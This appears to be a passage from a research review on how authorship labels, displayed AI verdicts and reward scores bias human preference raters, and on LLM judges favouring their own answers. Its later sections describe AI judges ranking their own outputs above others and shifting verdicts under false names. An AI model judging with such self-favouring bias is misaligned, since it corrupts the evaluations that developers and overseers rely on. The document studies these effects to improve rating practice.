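In the formula, b is 0.28 and t is 0.19. That value of t predicts that 54.7% of people would choose GPT-4 without labels, close to the actual 55.3%. If two texts were equally good, a b of 0.28 would give the one labelled "human" 57% of the votes, equivalent to a 48-point Elo lead.

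GPT-4 lost 7.5 points when its text was labelled correctly, more than the 5 points assumed earlier for GDPval graders who recognise an AI's work. Professionals comparing spreadsheets may react differently from people comparing literary pastiches.

The labels also differed in prestige. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some people may have been deferring to a published author. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only AI judges saw those labels. The human result therefore doesn't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of being told whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

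### Plainer labels, larger and smaller effects

An earlier label-swap experiment suggests that people favour the human label even without a famous name. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) collected 16,200 judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers compared rephrased Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs labelled only "Human Generated" or "AI Generated". The labels' effect was more than twice as large as in the Queneau experiment.

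*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect from the labels. The 846 participants compared human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "Why do bugs fly into lights?" About half saw true labels, the rest saw none, and no group saw swapped labels.

The table shows how often people chose the AI text. The last column uses b to estimate how often the text labelled "human" would win if the two texts were equally good.

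| Experiment | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | b | Human label's win rate between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 | 57% |
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 | 67% |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 | 69% |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 | 66% |
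| Parshakov and colleagues, general questions | 71% | 67% | not tested | 0.17 | 54% |

The title of the Parshakov paper continues "Until They Know It's AI", which overstates the result, since two thirds of people still chose the AI's answer when they knew a machine had written it. Even the small effect is uncertain. After adjusting for things like age and education, the researchers estimated it at 0.109 with a standard error of 0.051. But they calculated that error by grouping participants by gender, and using so few groups can make an estimate look more precise than it is. An ordinary calculation for 3,206 choices gives a standard error of about 0.08, in which case the adjusted effect could be due to chance.

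The Zhu results are the outlier, and the workers may be part of the reason. The researchers accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80%, a fairly low bar, and a worker in a hurry can pick the text marked "Human Generated" without reading either one. Zhu and colleagues threw out answers given in under 20 seconds, but that wouldn't catch someone who opened the task and did something else before answering. People in the Queneau experiment also decided faster when they had labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116.

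The workers in the Zhu study who saw no labels also had beliefs about authorship, because they had to guess which text was human before choosing. Their guesses were close to random for two of the three tasks, so any favouritism towards the text they thought was human would mostly have cancelled out in those tasks.

### The short-fiction experiment that found no penalty

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested authorship labels on short stories and found no reliable effect. They preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they had the results, which makes it harder to search the data for a publishable finding.

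Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one of them, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or to nobody. The 254 people in the final sample rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it, and whether they would recommend it, on scales from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.266).

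The unlabelled stories received the lowest ratings, which does not fit easily with the simple theory that readers mark AI down. Naming any author may raise ratings slightly, or the order may be due to chance.

This is good evidence against a large penalty, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. The gap between the human and AI labels was 0.20 points, with a margin of error from about −0.24 to +0.64. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes a much bigger project on creative writing, with 16 experiments and 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. On average, people rated the same writing 6.2% lower when they learned that AI was involved. A penalty of that size would be about 0.29 points on Todasco and Cesare's scale, well inside their margin of error. They would have needed roughly 370 readers per label to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but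 they had about 80.

An average effect near zero can also hide strong reactions among some people. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when they thought Claude had written it. Among those who liked AI, the difference disappeared. A developer who recruits AI enthusiasts as raters could therefore see a different effect from the authorship label than one who recruits novelists.

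The labels had one large effect, on how long people thought the story had taken to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the label named J. Taylor and 6 minutes when it named Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it was by an AI. Todasco and Cesare take this as evidence that people value effort, but people who enjoy a story may also assume that it took longer to write.

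### Choosing between two texts and rating one

The null result looks less isolated when the studies are put on a common scale. If Todasco and Cesare's ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw the human label would give a higher score than a random reader who saw the AI label about 54% of the time. The equivalent figure is 57% in the Queneau experiment and 54% in the Parshakov one. The comparison is rough because rating one story isn't the same as choosing between two. Still, apart from the Zhu study, these experiments may all have measured a small effect with different precision.

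Side-by-side choices make a small bias more visible, because a reader who finds two texts equally good still has to pick one. They also draw attention to the contrast, and Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024) found some evidence in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* that this matters. They had 68 business students rate 60 film synopses, half by people and half by a small language model, one at a time. One group knew only that the set was mixed, one knew who had written each synopsis, and one wrongly believed that AI had written them all.

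The AI synopses scored 2.11 out of 4 when authorship was hidden and 1.98 when it was revealed, a 6% fall. When readers thought everything came from AI, the score was 2.15. Readers in that group still gave lower scores for readability, but they found both kinds of synopsis more attractive and more creative. Marco and colleagues suggest that the students were pleasantly surprised by what a machine could do. People may therefore penalise AI mainly when they can compare it with a human. The human text may not need to be real, since the Michigan experiments found a penalty using samples that ChatGPT had written.

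Genre could also explain some of the differences, because a reader who wants to undo a mistake in a programming project may not care who wrote the instructions. But the experiments also differ in labels, participants and year, so comparing them can't show which factor matters most.

### Health answers and faulty arguments

Readers have good reason to care about the source of health information. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people without medical training to rate how much they trusted answers to health questions. Professionals wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half, and each kind appeared under both the human and the AI label.

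| Trust out of 5 | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The differences across each row show the label's effect, which averages 0.13 points, and the differences down each column show the text's effect, which is 0.23. Correct labels narrowed the gap here, but GPT-4o's answers still earned more trust than the professionals'.

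Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements. People looked at the answer more often when it was labelled "AI", and at the label more often when it was "human". Scepticism about AI can apparently make people read more carefully.

An experiment on faulty reasoning found a much larger effect in the same direction. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One comment argued that because a fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label.

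| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments got about 3.8 whatever the label. People who saw no label rated good arguments about 1.4 points above bad ones, and people who saw the AI label were about as critical. The human label made people more forgiving of bad arguments, which shrank the difference to about half a point. People who saw the human label also spent about three minutes less on the task.

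That is worrying for anyone who mixes human and AI answers in training comparisons, because a rater who sees that a person wrote a fluent but fallacious answer may scrutinize it less.

Labels seem to influence raters less when a mistake is easy to check. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when the labels were true, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labelled as human. With groups that small, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped. A stray "e" is easier to spot than a weak argument from tradition.

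### When the assisting model wrote one of the answers

Most preference raters compare two AI answers, so the label "AI" would apply to both and its effect would cancel out of the formula. None of these experiments used a label that applies to only one answer, such as "drafted by your assistant". The effect of that label would not cancel out, and it could raise or lower that answer's share of votes, depending on whether the rater trusts the assistant.

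The nearest evidence comes from texts with mixed authorship. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected essays and stories from 407 people. Some wrote alone, some had ChatGPT polish their drafts, and some had ChatGPT write the draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people rated the results, and about half of them were told how each text was written.

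Telling raters that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered their scores for both essays and stories, but the effect was weaker when ChatGPT had only edited. Disclosure also tended to make raters disagree more about the same text, and raters who were confident in their own writing marked AI-assisted work down more. The added disagreement is a problem for developers because it makes the votes noisier, even if the average barely changes.

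In the fallacy experiment, participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. They were as forgiving of fallacies labeled "human with AI assistance" as of those labeled "human". *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports similar comments from readers, one of whom didn't mind AI editing about 10% of a text on industrial equipment because it seemed only to fill in missing parts. But the Michigan researchers found that presenting creative writing as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. Readers may accept AI help more readily in technical writing than in creative writing.

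These studies show that people can judge a text differently after learning what part AI played in it. Extending this finding to a rater's own assistant is an inference, because the readers had no working relationship with the AI and nobody had given them a reason to trust or resent it.

### Rating text you helped to write

A rater may also have helped write one of the answers. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a draft, rewrites two paragraphs, and then has to judge whether the result is better than another model's answer. The rater knows which answer is which, has put work into one of them, and may have edited it to suit their own taste.

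The closest test is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. An AI then wrote a version from each person's notes, rating or full paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their view. Finally, the writer chose the version they preferred for communicating their opinion.

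Writers preferred the AI version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, with no strict preference in the rest. The paragraph they had written from scratch took them the most effort, but any bias towards it for that reason was too weak to outweigh what they liked about the AI version.

This result doesn't show whether editing a text makes people like it more. Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly, so most of them were approving a text rather than co-writing it. The AI paragraphs may also have been better. Readers who didn't know which was which rated them 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. Those readers scored the paragraphs on 29 qualities instead of choosing between two versions, so there is no blind choice to compare with the writers' 63%.

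Indirect evidence suggests that raters may also favor text they have edited. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had 50 people compare AI answers and secretly swapped the answer they chose for the one they rejected, 200 times in total. Some participants missed the swap and gave reasons for preferring the answer they had just turned down. People sometimes defend a choice because they believe they made it, and they might defend an edit for the same reason. The comparison is limited, though, because editing an answer can take an hour while choosing one takes a moment.

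A developer could test this by showing each pair of unmarked answers to two people, the one who edited one of the answers and someone new. If editors choose the edited version 60% of the time and newcomers choose it 55% of the time, the extra 5 points come from having done the editing. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,600 comparisons in each group, which is feasible for a company that already collects tens of thousands.

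### Keeping the drafter away from the vote

It is simpler to assume that the bias might exist and give the comparison to someone who didn't help write either answer. In the two studies above, Li and colleagues barred everyone who had written a text from rating any, and Röttger and colleagues recruited separate readers. In a company, the software that assigns comparisons can check the editing log and skip anyone who worked on either answer. It should pick at random from the remaining raters, because someone who always receives the same colleague's edits will soon learn to recognise them.

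The new rater also needs a copy without tracked changes, comments, version numbers or a "last edited by" line, because these show which answer somebody worked on. The marks an assistant leaves, such as coloured highlights around its suggestions or an opening line like "Here is the rewritten version:", show this too. Haverals and Martin deleted such opening lines from GPT-4's passages. The developer can keep the full history in a separate file for later analysis.

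Both answers should go through the same cleaning. If staff paste only the edited answer into a plain text box, it loses its bold and headings, and the missing formatting identifies it. It also helps to include some pairs in which the assistant drafted both answers or neither. Otherwise raters who know how the project works may try to guess which answer in each pair is the assistant's.

A rater who uses the assistant every day may still recognise its prose style. But these measures remove the rater's stake in their own edits, which hiding information could not do while the same person edited and voted.

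The main drawback of hiding authorship is that raters can lose what an editor knows. An editor who has spent an hour checking one medical answer may know that the other gives a wrong dosage, which a newcomer could easily miss. The editor can pass this on as a short list of facts with sources that applies to both answers and mentions neither. Since editors may list only the facts that their own version gets right, a second person should check the list before raters see it.

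## Showing raters an AI's verdict and confidence

Besides listing checked facts, an assisting model can show raters its own verdict on which answer is better, with a number for how confident it is. This helps when the verdict is right, but a wrong verdict can cause over-reliance, where raters do worse on those items than they would have done alone.

### Checking Gemini's sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured both effects at Google DeepMind. They asked people from an online panel whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Trained fact-checkers had already decided the correct label for each of the 1,918 sentences by majority vote. Preference raters do a different job, but this task has an answer key, which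 preferences lack.

The assisting model was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. If 24 of 40 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", the model's confidence in it was 60%.

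Over the whole set, the model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. A human check is most useful on these sentences, which are also where showing raters the model's verdict is most likely to mislead them.

### Ten groups, ten displays

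The researchers then divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help. Six others saw different amounts of the model's output:

- search results only
- search results and the selected evidence
- a verdict only
- a verdict and confidence
- evidence, reasoning and a verdict
- evidence, reasoning, a verdict and confidence

Two more groups saw reasoning, confidence or both, but no verdict. The last group saw a debate, which consisted of two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

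Of the nine displays tested, only search results with evidence raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences by a statistically significant amount, from 67.3% unassisted to 73.3% (p = 0.023). A figure caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown below. The gain is less certain than the p-value suggests, because with nine displays compared with one baseline, chance alone could produce at least one result this strong up to 19% of the time. A later run with the same display reached 75.1%, but it allowed people from earlier rounds to take part and had no unassisted group for comparison.

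The breakdown shows what the averages hide. The last two figures in the right-hand column are rough conversions from the paper's regression results.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 45% |

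Showing raters the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the gains slightly outweighed the losses, and the group that saw everything except confidence averaged 69.8% accuracy. The raters were there to catch the AI's mistakes, but this group caught fewer than half of them, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss this problem.

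A verdict with confidence and no explanation also caused over-reliance, lowering raters' accuracy to roughly 53% on cases the AI got wrong. The drop with a bare verdict was not statistically significant, but the drop with a verdict and confidence only just was (p = 0.042), so these results don't show that a bare verdict is safe. The debate caused no over-reliance, but raters who saw it had the lowest overall accuracy, at 64.9%. It put twice as much text on the screen as any other display, and raters may have ignored it.

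### Warnings, bonuses and attitudes to AI

All of this happened even though every display carried a notice that the AI's output could be misleading, and the tutorial told raters to be critical of it. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found that a bonus made no difference. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who were more favourable to AI missed more of its errors. A displayed verdict could therefore affect two groups of raters differently even if they are equally skilled and equally well paid.

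Participants also rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right ones, when they had to type in the correct figure after each rejection. Some companies might ask raters to justify a vote against the AI, hoping to make them think harder. This could simply make raters agree more often if disagreeing means writing a paragraph and agreeing takes only one click.

### Practised raters do worse with the full display

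By a later round at DeepMind, the raters' unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 hard sentences, they scored 74.1% without help and 70.0% with the full display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence (p = 0.004). Showing only the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

Deferring to a mediocre adviser hurts good raters more than weaker ones. A rater who is 74.1% accurate and copies a 60.5% accurate model on a random 30% of sentences will end up 70.0% accurate. The display could therefore have lowered the raters' accuracy this much even if they didn't trust the AI very much.

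People who compare AI answers for a living are experienced raters, so this round is probably a better guide to their work than the earlier one. This result also means a company can't test a display once on new recruits and assume it will still help a year later.

### Why a reward score resembles a verdict

Suppose a rater's screen shows a reward score of 2.1 for Answer A and 1.1 for Answer B. The higher score shows which answer the reward model rates as better, and the gap shows by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. Seeing the two scores is therefore much like seeing a verdict for A with 73% confidence. The scores also come without any evidence that the rater could check.

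People respond to an AI's confidence numbers even when the numbers don't track accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the displayed certainty was high and 46.5% of the time when it was low. The researchers had picked the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence, so having it available didn't eliminate the number's influence. The study used only eight claims, though, and the high-certainty ones may have been more believable for other reasons.

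### Over-reliance without an answer key

DeepMind's researchers could count how many of the AI's mistakes their raters accepted, but this is impossible with preferences. If a rater would have chosen A but votes for B after seeing that B has the higher score, nobody can look up which choice was correct.

An experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows what over-reliance might look like in such data. Crowdworkers read quotes from community conversations, mostly about vaccination in New York, and marked the themes that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people marked each quote. When they worked without help, their majority vote included only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked for the same quotes. When other workers saw GPT-4's picks as suggestions, their majority vote included 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display.

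The workers also agreed with one another more. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Developers usually take high agreement as a sign of good data, but here it came partly from everyone seeing the same suggestions. The suggestions also changed which themes the workers chose. A majority marked "Basing decisions on data" on 4 quotes without suggestions and on 19 with them, which would give a health department a different picture of why people get vaccinated.

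GPT-4 also appeared to improve, although its answers did not change. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, was 0.47 when the researchers graded it against the answers of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Some of the added agreement may have come from suggestions that correctly pointed out themes the workers had overlooked, but nobody can tell how much without an answer key.

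The same thing could happen to a reward model. Let rA and rB be the scores on the screen, and c the weight that raters give them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + c × (rA − rB))))

When c is 0.5, an answer A that scores 1 point higher than an equally good answer gets 62% of the votes instead of 50%. A developer who checked how often the reward model predicts people's choices would conclude that the model had improved.

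Training on those votes would also preserve the reward model's errors. Suppose the current model overrates answers with bullet points by 0.4, and raters have no such bias themselves. Training the next model on votes cast without the scores would remove the error. With the scores visible and c at 0.5, half of the error would remain in the new votes. The developer can't safely remove the remaining error by adding the displayed score to the regression, as style control does with length, because the score also reflects real differences in quality. The developer could measure c by showing the scores to a random half of raters.

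### A test with a driving game

The closest experiment on showing people reward numbers used a simple driving game. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes how people saw pairs of short routes a vehicle had taken across a grid and were asked which showed better behaviour. One group of 39 saw the points the vehicle had earned on each route, and another group of 43 saw each route's regret, which measures how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible ones. A third group of 42 saw no numbers.

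Both groups' choices moved towards the numbers (p < 0.01 for each), although the researchers never told anyone to use them. The two measures can rank routes differently. A vehicle that stops for a nearby coin may earn more points within the clip, while one that drives straight towards a much larger prize has less regret. The researchers could therefore influence which kind of driving people voted for by choosing which number to display.

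Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful because an algorithm can learn more from raters' votes when everyone judges by the same standard. In most of their comparisons, rewards learned from such votes led to near-perfect driving more often. This is a reasonable argument for showing raters a number that defines what they are meant to judge.

The result from the game doesn't carry over well to reward scores for chatbot answers. The game's numbers came from its actual scoring rules, which participants had learned beforehand, so they weren't wrong to follow them. A chatbot's reward model only estimates what earlier raters liked, and the estimate can be wrong.

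### How firmly people hold their preferences

A displayed score has the most influence on raters who don't have a strong view. Suppose the displayed score is 1 point higher for B than for A, and c is again 0.5. A rater who would have chosen A 95% of the time without seeing the score now chooses it 92% of the time. An indifferent rater's chance of choosing A falls from 50% to 38%.

Many preferences seem fairly weak. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The preferences they first called slight were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

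*Aligning to Illusions* secretly swapped people's choices and found choice blindness, psychologists' term for not noticing that one's choice has been replaced. Although participants had to explain in writing why the swapped answer was better, they objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

In one case, a participant was asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this answer for being specific and accurate.

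The 91% failure rate probably overstates how often people missed the swap. A swap counted as detected only if the written explanation explicitly mentioned it, so complaining that the answer was bad wasn't enough. When responses to a questionnaire at the end were included, 40% of participants showed some awareness, and some may have noticed but not wanted to argue with the website. People can also forget which answer they picked and still have had a good reason for picking it. Because the swap came after the vote, the experiment didn't test whether a score shown beforehand would have changed the vote. It does suggest that raters can't be relied on to object when something on the screen contradicts their judgment.

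Close calls may matter more in training than raters' weak preferences on them suggest. The same study trained reward models on data with 30% of the votes reversed. Reversing votes on the closest pairs nearly wiped out what the models had learned, while reversing them on the clearest pairs left most of it intact. The usual accuracy check was poor at detecting reversed votes, since accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when a random 10% were reversed. Showing raters a score would do less harm than reversing their votes outright, because the score is often right, but it would mainly influence the same close calls.

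### Using the score behind the scenes

A developer can benefit from an AI's confidence score without showing it to raters. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the human raters also had the search results and evidence. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

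The fact-checking model produced many outputs for each sentence. The researchers took the outputs that reached the majority verdict and showed raters the one that a reward model scored highest, without showing the score.

When collecting preferences, a company could use the reward model's choice for pairs with a large gap in scores and send the close pairs to people. Votes are least stable on close pairs, so each would need several raters. Sending people a random sample of the large-gap pairs as well would let them catch cases where the reward model is confident but wrong, which they would otherwise never see.

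Alternatively, people can vote on everything and the developer can combine their votes with the scores afterwards. Suppose the developer wants to predict which answer most raters would prefer without seeing a score. The reward model gives A an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. One rater votes for B, and a single vote matches the majority 70% of the time, which gives odds of 3 to 7 for A. If the model's errors are unrelated to the rater's, multiplying the odds gives 12 to 7, or a 63% chance for A.

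That calculation works only if the score is hidden until the rater has voted. A rater who has seen the score might vote for A partly because of it, and multiplying the odds would then count the same information twice.

### Showing the score after a first answer

The other option is to record the rater's choice, then reveal the score and allow a revision. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment that compared this order with showing the AI's advice from the start. Participants estimated whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and the original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders.

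Guo and colleagues looked at what people did when their own judgment and the AI's differed. They separated two ways of losing accuracy. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They calculate them as

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

Here R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information, and R0 is the score from always following the human or the AI, whichever is better overall. B is the score people actually achieved. Rm is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as those people did.

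Suppose a rater and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Always following the AI would give 60 correct answers, so R0 is 60. If the available clues are good enough to identify who is right in every case, R is 100. The rater follows the AI 80 times, which is 20 too many, so even with perfect judgment about when to follow it, the rater could get at most 80 right. The rater actually gets 66 right. Reliance loss is (100 − 80) / 40 = 0.50, and discrimination loss is (80 − 66) / 40 = 0.35.

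In the reanalysis, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed it at a more suitable rate (lower reliance loss) but were no better at recognising when it was right (slightly higher discrimination loss). This modestly supports delaying the advice, though the task was one where the right answer eventually becomes known.

For preference data, showing the score only after the rater has voted is useful even if the revised vote is no better, because the developer gets a first vote that the score for that pair couldn't have influenced. The first vote should go into the training data. The revised vote can help find pairs that deserve a second look, for instance because the score drew attention to a mistake the rater had missed. The software should lock the first vote and keep it visible, since the choice-blindness results suggest that many raters wouldn't notice if it changed.

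Even first votes may not stay fully blind. After seeing 50 scores, a rater may have worked out that the reward model gives higher scores to long answers with headings, and may start to anticipate its scores. Holding back all the scores until the end of a batch would slow this learning. A company that only wants to know where raters and the reward model disagree can avoid the problem by comparing their judgments itself and never showing raters the scores.

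## AI judges told the author's name or an earlier score

Developers who can't afford thousands of human votes often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. Names and scores can influence an LLM judge too, because anything in its prompt can affect its output. The judge may also have written one of the answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than other judges do.

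LLM judges allow a cleaner test than people do, because a researcher can give the same judge the same answers with and without names, and the judge has no memory of the earlier round. People may remember an answer they have already rated, so experiments with them usually compare separate groups.

### Eight models grade their own medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran this test with clinical questions from US doctors. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered all 620 questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers appeared in random order and without names.

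A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, allows for this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Suppose there are four models, A to D, and B, C and D rank A's answer 2nd, 3rd and 4th, an average of 3. If A ranks its own answer 1st, the bias is 3 − 1 = +2. If the others had also ranked it 1st, the bias would be 0.

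When names were hidden, all eight judges favoured their own answers, with an average bias of +1.22 places. The table's two columns of average ranks were calculated from the win rates and biases in the paper.

| Judge | Own answers' average rank from this judge | Their average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias, names hidden | Change when names were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | −0.09 |
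| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | −0.06 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, but the other judges also rated its answers highly. GPT-5.6 Sol is more worrying because it put answers near the top that the others placed slightly below the middle. Using Sol as the only judge would badly distort the ranking.

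The average slightly overstates how far judges moved their own answers. Whenever a judge moves its own answer up a place, another answer moves down. If all eight judges do this, each answer also drops slightly in the other seven rankings. Allowing for that, a bias of 1.22 means judges moved their own answers up by about 1.07 places.

The judges had scored the answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before ranking them. Dropping the criteria made little difference to the bias, which was +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. It was smaller, at +0.53 to +0.62, when the models judged whole consultations with a simulated patient.

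### What happened when the names were visible

For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the same answers with the models' names attached. Showing the names reduced the judges' average bias toward their own answers from 1.24 to 1.15 places, or about 8%. The drop was 0.094 places, with a margin of error from 0.040 to 0.148. Perhaps some judges compensated once they could see which answer was theirs, but the study didn't test this.

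Hiding the names didn't remove the bias because the judges could still read the answers. They may have recognised their own style, since the best models can often name the lab behind a text, or preferred it without recognising it. They may also have rated their own answers higher because they agreed with the content. A model that favours a particular drug for a condition will recommend it in its answer, then mark down answers that recommend something else.

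*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) presents evidence for both style and agreement. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their reasoning, then compared their own answers with other models'. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it.

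Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to shrink further, but it grew. With the difference in style gone, the judges seem to have chosen the answer whose conclusion they agreed with, and rewriting can't hide an answer's conclusion without changing what the answer says.

Some apparent self-preference may be poor judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how often it still voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained.

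Guessing could explain part of the Ansari result. A judge that often guesses will place answers closer to the middle of the ranking (4.5 out of 8), which helps a model whose answers are weak. This alone could explain the biases of the two Qwen models. But guessing would have moved Opus's answers down, and it could have raised Sol's by only about 0.2 places.

The other judges could also be wrong about an answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was deserved. Undeserved self-preference persisted particularly on questions the judge had answered badly. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished comparing their judges with doctors, so they can't yet tell how much of Sol's high ratings of its own answers is justified. They also ran each condition only once.

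### False names on blog posts

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found much larger effects from names. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote posts of about 200 words for the same ten titles. All three then judged the 30 posts without names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names.

Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45.3% of the time when the posts had no names and 11.3% when they had their true names. When its posts carried the name "Claude", it chose them 51.4% of the time. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under the name "Gemini". The researchers report that these shares shifted by up to 50 percentage points.

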